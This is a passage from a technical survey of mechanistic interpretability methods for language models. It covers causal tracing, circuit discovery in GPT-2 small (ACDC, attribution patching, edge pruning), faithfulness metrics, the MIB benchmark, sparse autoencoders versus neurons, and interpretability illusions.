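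Later studies partly confirmed the pattern Meng and colleagues found. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention layers mattered more in models based on Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the MLP site in LLaMA-3-8B and in Qwen2.5-7B, where early attention made only a secondary contribution. The Qwen model Choe and colleagues featured is much smaller, with 1.5 billion weights, so the two results may not conflict.

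Tracing is less reliable for identifying a particular layer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the tracing effect peaks at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt is worded. Park and Jo also traced facts in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other, so they chose where to edit by testing edits at different layers.

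More detailed localisation may still help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that selecting individual neurons led to better edits than methods that rely on causal tracing. However, nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers cannot check whether the selected location is correct. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this by fixing which weights will store certain information before the model learns it.

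### A circuit for choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour from input to output. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a task called indirect object identification. The model preferred the correct name (here "Mary") to the repeated one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. To make corrupted prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Carol gave a bottle of milk to", so that no name was the obvious answer.

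Ordinary patching does not show how a head influences the output. Suppose head B copies the output of head A, and the final score is 2A + 3B. Changing A from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 5, of which 2 comes directly from A and 3 comes through B. To separate such routes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures how a sender affects a chosen receiver directly:

1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted prompt, and store all activations.
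2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's corrupted activation. Hold every other attention head at its original value, let the MLPs recompute, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it recompute. The change in logit difference measures the importance of the path.

In the example, the path from A to the output has an effect of 2, and the path from A to B has an effect of 3.

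Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

| Group | Heads | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
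| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass information about each word to the next position, for the induction heads |

Wang and colleagues tested these functions further. They checked what the name movers would write to the output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position. Reversing only the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred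 "John", whereas reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77. The model therefore relies more on where "John" first appeared than on the name itself.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers to check that they had missed nothing. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads began copying the name. Such compensation can make an important component look dispensable. They speculated that the compensation results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

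### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance the circuit keeps on its own. They replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average on corrupted prompts. The averages keep information such as the sentence's grammar but remove the particular names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

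A faithful circuit can leave out much of what the model does. If a model has two equally good routes to an answer, a circuit containing only one of them will perform just as well. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Omitting heads that lower the right answer's logit can offset omitting heads that raise it, so a circuit may score well on faithfulness because two errors cancel.

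To test completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. If the model had two parallel routes and the circuit included only one, removing that route would disable the circuit but not the model. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which the researchers built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference.

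A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. A backup head appears useless while the name movers are present, so for each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. They found one for every head, although the smallest effects were about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. Because the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands over the milk. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence was about John. This result is useful for quality assurance because knowledge of the circuit led to a failing test case, though Wang and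 colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found the case without it.

The study explains one type of sentence in one small model, and leaves the role of the MLPs largely unexplained. Researchers still use the circuit to try out new methods, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) does, because the roles of its heads are already documented. The size of the circuit depends on the criterion it must meet. In GPT-2 small, three heads are enough to meet the criterion in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) at a threshold of 0.9, and four are enough at 0.95.

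### How the corruption and the score change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated both studies with different settings. For facts in GPT-2 XL, they compared the effects of adding noise to the subject and swapping in a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16. Across various settings, the peak from noise was two to five times as high as the peak from swapping.

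Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On ordinary prompts about John and Mary, the name movers gave 58 percent of their attention to the correct name, "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the name movers split their attention almost evenly, with 26 percent on "Mary" and 21 percent on "John". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" left the mechanism intact and reversed the answer. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after this swap, but only 49 percent of it after noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

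The choice of word to corrupt also had a large effect. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching single heads found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Their explanation is that each corruption traces different information, just as swapping between the prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden traces only what distinguishes the two people.

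Measuring probability instead of logit difference can hide components that work against the right answer. After the second "John" was changed to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of 0.027 or more. Patching one of the two negative name movers lowered the probability by 0.022, so that head was not detected. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

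Restoring several layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, can also exaggerate the importance of a location. In GPT-2 XL, restoring windows of three, five and ten MLP layers gave peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, so the result applies to the window as a whole rather than to the layer at its centre.

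Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words instead of adding noise, using the logit difference, and patching single layers first. They tested only restoration, on models with up to 6 billion weights. Researchers still use the basic procedure. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, teaches it with the same two landmarks. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) includes patching experiments on newer models, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek. It shows how much results vary between prompts with 95 percent intervals, computed by resampling the prompts 1,000 times.

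## 2023 to 2026: automatic search for circuits and the choice of units

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for choosing "Mary" by hand, using the result of each patching experiment to choose the next. A program can run such experiments instead, but there are many. Researchers usually represent the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Patching each edge separately on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million runs.

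Larger models have far more edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code. Patching single neurons would take even more runs, one for each activation. Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, computes 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Removing connections one at a time

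Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with a procedure called ACDC:

1. Start with every edge in place, and store the activations from the corrupted prompts.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back towards the input.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value, and measure how far the model's predictions move from those of the full model.
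4. If the distance grows by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well on the sentences about John and Mary. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference to decide which edges to remove, ACDC missed the negative name movers, the heads that work against the right answer. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds.

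ACDC cannot restore an edge that it has removed. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. Removing the first has no effect, so ACDC discards it and then keeps the second, which is now essential. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first. Conmy and colleagues found in one of their experiments that the order of testing changed the result.

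### Estimating many effects at once

Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching without running most of the patches. It relies on the backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how a small change in each activation would change the output score. One backward pass gives these rates of change, the gradients, for every activation in the network. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge that carries activation e, the estimate is

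change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e,

where L is the output score and the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the clean and corrupted activations. Take a network with a single activation z and the output

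y = min(z, 5).

If z is 10 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers y from 5 to 0, a change of −5. But y is saturated at z = 10, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is −10 × 0 = 0. EAP would therefore discard an activation that determines the output. The estimate can also be too large. If z is 4 on the clean input and 10 on the corrupted one, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 6, although y rises by only 1.

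Errors of this kind are common in trained models. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. EAP nevertheless recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A method can rank edges usefully even when its estimates for individual edges are poor, but testers should not report those estimates as measured effects.

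Hanna and colleagues corrected for saturation by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs, an idea borrowed from integrated gradients, the saliency method. In their version, EAP-IG, the score of an edge from node u to node v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v, with the gradients taken at the inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on them, and k runs from 1 to m. In the example, five steps give z the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so its average is 0.4 and the estimate becomes −10 × 0.4 = −4. More steps would bring it closer to −5. Hanna and colleagues used five, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP but still needs far less compute than patching.

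They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the model's performance until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP had missed the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG found. On the sentences about John and Mary, however, both methods levelled off at about 60 percent of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on true patching effects soon passed 80 percent.

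Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention, which occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and approximate only what comes after. The other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To break up such cancellations, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

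Kramár and colleagues use the improved method, AtP\*, to decide which components to patch first, and measure their effects with ordinary patching. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect the method could still have missed. This approach is sensible for quality assurance because the approximation saves time, but the reported effects come from real interventions.

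All these scores consider each edge separately. Edge pruning, developed by Bhaskar and colleagues, searches for a whole set of edges at once. It gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1, which blends the edge's clean and corrupted activations. Training adjusts the masks to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the model's predictions the same. The researcher then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On a varied set of sentences like the one about John and Mary, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many edges as edge pruning for an equally faithful circuit.

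Bhaskar and colleagues also applied it to CodeLlama-13B on the task of evaluating expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". They found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. Each circuit had roughly 1,500 edges, about 0.04 percent of the model's total, and matched the full model's performance. The larger circuit contained 62.7 percent of the smaller one's edges, and each circuit also worked well on the other kind of prompt.

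### A circuit's score depends on how researchers remove the rest

Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness as Wang and colleagues did, by ablating everything outside it. A common score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the output score, often the logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same score as the full model.

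Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace their activations with, and at which words. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had made the same choices. They rescored the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had kept 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score. Using activations from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating a component at every word instead of only at the words where the circuit excluded it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular words. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100 percent.

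The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 percent. Scoring each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues found differences of this kind in the real circuit, along with a few prompts on which it scored tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100 percent can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

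Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were set by a compiler so that it calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of the same length. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input preserves this information, so the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the information, and the model fails. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but had searched with activations from other inputs, so their methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and for defining the correct circuit, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. The ablation is therefore part of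 the estimand, and needs to be stated with any circuit score.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, shows how much results can still vary on GPT-2 small. The table gives some of its results for the John and Mary task. The first score measures how much of the behaviour returns when the circuit's activations are patched in, and the second measures how much remains when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. Recall is the share of the important heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit that the method found.

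| Method | Patching score | Zero-ablation score | Recall of known heads | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.600 | 87 |
| EAP-GP, another gradient method | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 0.133 | 3,322 |
| CDT, which decomposes activations | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 25 |

EAP-GP has a perfect score on one test and a poor one on the other. CDT has a perfect zero-ablation score although it found none of the known heads, so a high score cannot confirm that a search has found the known circuit. These figures are not a general ranking of the methods, because they come from one random seed and one circuit size, and the methods were used to select whole components, whereas ACDC was designed to select edges.

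### A common benchmark

Until 2025, most researchers tested new methods on a few tasks they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models and prompts. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The leaderboard scores methods on hidden examples, separate from the public ones that researchers can use for development.

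MIB has two tracks. The first tests how well methods find circuits, at sizes from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, and lower is better. For two equally weighted circuits with faithfulness 0.8 and 1.6, CPR is 1.2 and CMD is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. The second circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which improves CPR but worsens CMD. CMD is therefore more relevant for a tester who wants to know how the model works, including what makes it fail.

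The table shows CMD for some of the methods.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients for whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
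| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

EAP-IG did best on average across both scores. Patching every edge did surprisingly badly on Qwen, although it measures exactly what the gradient methods estimate. It was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of removing one edge while all the others remain, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once.

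The second track tests whether a method can find a given variable of a proposed algorithm, by swapping activations between inputs as in an interchange intervention. Each method first re-expresses a layer's activations, then selects the part that holds the variable. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers. The carried digit is the 1 that a person carries when adding 17 and 25.

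| What the researcher swaps | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | A city's continent, Gemma-2 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 44 | 48 | 35 |

DAS scored highest throughout, as expected, because it is the only method that learns its directions from the algorithm under test. No method found convincing evidence of a carried digit, and the models may not compute one. In every task in this track, the researchers left out examples that the model answered wrongly. The track's results therefore concern how models reach correct answers, and a tester who wants to explain failures needs further experiments.

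*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports improvements on both tracks of the contest. One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised CPR for names in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. A full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so these circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effects changed sign when it resampled the prompts. Its CMD scores were especially good on most tasks, but on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. On the second track, a team improved accuracy with non-linear maps. This improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sutter and colleagues had shown that such maps can fit algorithms to untrained networks.

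The two scores diverge even more sharply in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which compares JUNTALEARNER, a method that accounts for interactions between components, with the rival method MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. Summed over the twelve combinations, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JUNTALEARNER and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a possible 12.

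### What to use as the parts of a circuit

An automatic search can only find circuits made of the kind of unit it searches over. A circuit of attention heads is small and easy to test, but a single head may do several things. Neurons are smaller units, and a subspace, such as one found by DAS, can isolate a variable spread over many neurons. But DAS requires a researcher to specify the variable first, and a tester looking for unexpected behaviour may not know which variable to specify.

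Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for units without such guidance. The method is based on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share neurons. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if the network represents them as directions 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three concepts, so its activation is hard to interpret, but each direction stands for one concept.

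A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation a as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where each dᵢ is a learned direction, each fᵢ says how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. In 2023, Anthropic researchers turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

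A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore replace the MLP's computation, rather than describing an activation the network has already computed, as an autoencoder's features do.

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features as the nodes of circuits, which they called sparse feature circuits. An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so they added the remaining error, ε, as a node of its own:

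a = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε.

With ε included, the network's output stays exactly the same. They then estimated each node's indirect effect with gradients and kept the nodes with the largest effects. Hanna and colleagues note that one version of this estimate resembles EAP-IG, but averages over blends of activations instead of blends of inputs. Marks and colleagues also used the circuits to repair a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but had learned to rely on gender. A person inspected the features in its circuit, and the researchers ablated those that seemed irrelevant to professions. Unlike CARE's repairs, this method gives an engineer a stated reason for each change, provided the person has understood the features correctly.

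### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research journal, describes one of them as a study of the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has five steps:

1. Train a transcoder whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.
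2. Build a replacement model for one prompt by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs. Hold the attention patterns, which determine where each head looks, at the values they had in the original model.
3. At every layer and word, add an error term equal to the original MLP output minus the transcoder's output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature, input word and error term contributes to later features and to the output. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little.
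5. Suppress or strengthen features in the original model, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The error terms make the replacement model agree exactly with the original on the chosen prompt. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder gives 8, the error term adds the missing 2. This agreement is therefore not evidence that the graph is right. The error terms are also unexplained, so if much of the influence on an answer passes through them, the graph leaves much of the computation unexplained. Since the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also does not show why a head attended to one word and not another.

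The fifth step provides the causal evidence. In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the features represent the state, though only on that prompt. *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article about later Anthropic work, lists poetry planning and circuits shared between languages among the other behaviours the company traced in the same model.

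### The case for studying neurons directly

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the task about cities, states and capitals in another model, using MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. They too found small groups of neurons that represent intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the answer by intervening on these neurons. On the subject–verb agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used, about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They conclude that neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, so researchers can trace circuits without training a second model.

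In October and November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued for a broader conclusion. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata found that with ordinary changes to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

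The essay also reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. About 90 percent of these positive and negative sides had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so the difference does not show how much networks have changed. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This flexibility is a risk because a person who already knows that a neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" can find a link between them, but would hardly have predicted the second from the first.

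The companion study gives stronger evidence because it includes interventions and tests of predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLPs for each word. In each run they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in those MLPs, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents experiment on individual neurons and write short descriptions of what each one does. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

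In a further test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. The replacement repaired 73 percent of the damage it could have repaired. This result connects the description with what the network does, unlike a human rating or the 95 percent figure. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to any given neuron, and text on nearly the same subject would be a harder comparison.

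Ablating the weak activations could still make a few answers much worse without raising the average loss much. A repair by CARE could do the same without lowering overall accuracy much. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions, and find that their descriptions of neurons work best for strong activations.

Results on learned features are also mixed. In MIB, selected autoencoder features did no better than selected coordinates of the same activation. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they include positions in the residual stream, which differ from the MLP neurons that Goodfire studies. The comparison is therefore evidence against the autoencoders tested, but it does not show that MLP neurons are the right units. It also concerns variables that researchers had named in advance, whereas autoencoders are attractive mainly because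 they may find variables nobody has thought of. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that training autoencoders is more art than science, and that their features did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's output.

A fair causal comparison of autoencoder features and MLP neurons would use the same prompts, ablations and size of intervention for both. Changing the same number of units is not enough, since changing one feature usually shifts every coordinate of an activation, while changing one neuron alters a single number inside the MLP. The choice between them may also be less stark than it appears in the dispute. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) keeps neurons as the basic units but searches for groups of them that support recurring behaviours, so explaining what a model does may require a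 group of neurons even when the individual neurons are interpretable.

### J-space

Anthropic proposed a larger unit in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), the company identified a small internal workspace that Claude uses to hold and manipulate ideas without putting them into words, while far more computation runs automatically outside it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write that this "J-space" lies in a band of intermediate layers and holds content that the model can report. They compare it with the global neuronal workspace, a theory of how the human brain makes information consciously available. Axios notes that Anthropic has not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything.

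A probe can show that J-space contains an idea, but not that Claude uses it. Suppose J-space contains "spider" while Claude works out how many legs an animal has. If replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from eight to six, and equally large changes in random directions do not, Claude is using the contents of J-space. To support the further claim that J-space is separate from automatic computation, disrupting it must impair multi-step reasoning but leave routine tasks such as grammar largely intact.

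## 2023 to 2026: interventions that give misleading answers

Swapping part of a model can produce the predicted answer through a route that the model never uses on its own. This can mislead researchers, who usually conclude from such a result that the model relies on the swapped part in normal use. Other interventions make an important component look unnecessary.

### Swaps that activate a dormant pathway

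Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input, x, three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. h₁ is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is dormant because it is zero on every input. Suppose a researcher copies activations from a source input of 5 into a run on a base input of 1.

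| What the researcher swaps | Hidden activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The source activation has a component of 5/√2 along v and the base activation has 1/√2, so the swap adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The two inputs differ in h₁ but not in h₂, yet the swap spreads the difference over both neurons and activates h₂. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped h₃.

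Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions along which swapping activations gives the predicted output, so it can find directions of either kind. Makelov and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 small with sentences about John and Mary that differed only in which name came first. They searched the MLP in layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. Swapping along the direction DAS found still removed 46.7 percent of the logit difference. This MLP reduces 3,072 inner activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected from its output. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect.

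They found similar directions for facts, including one along which a swap makes a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They also showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resemble interventions along a single direction. An edit can therefore create a new route through an MLP whether or not that MLP stores the fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits worked in so many layers.

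Makelov and colleagues expect such directions wherever one component passes information to another through the residual stream, bypassing an MLP that isn't needed for the task. The MLP's activations still vary with the information in the stream, and its weights can write to the direction that the later component reads. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, agree that the effect will be common but regard it as a fact about how networks spread information across neurons, not an illusion. For example, a network that computes x − x + x can be described as copying its input in two ways, and neither description is the only correct one.

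Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. Swaps in its MLP layers made the wrong name more likely than the right one at most 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components share this task, so a swap in one of them matters if it removes almost half of the logit difference, even if it rarely changes the answer. The objection is also weaker for the experiments on facts, where swaps did change the answer.

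To check a direction, a tester can remove its disconnected part and swap again, then swap the whole component. In the layer 8 MLP, the effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with effects of 141, 128 and 124 percent. (Above 100 percent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

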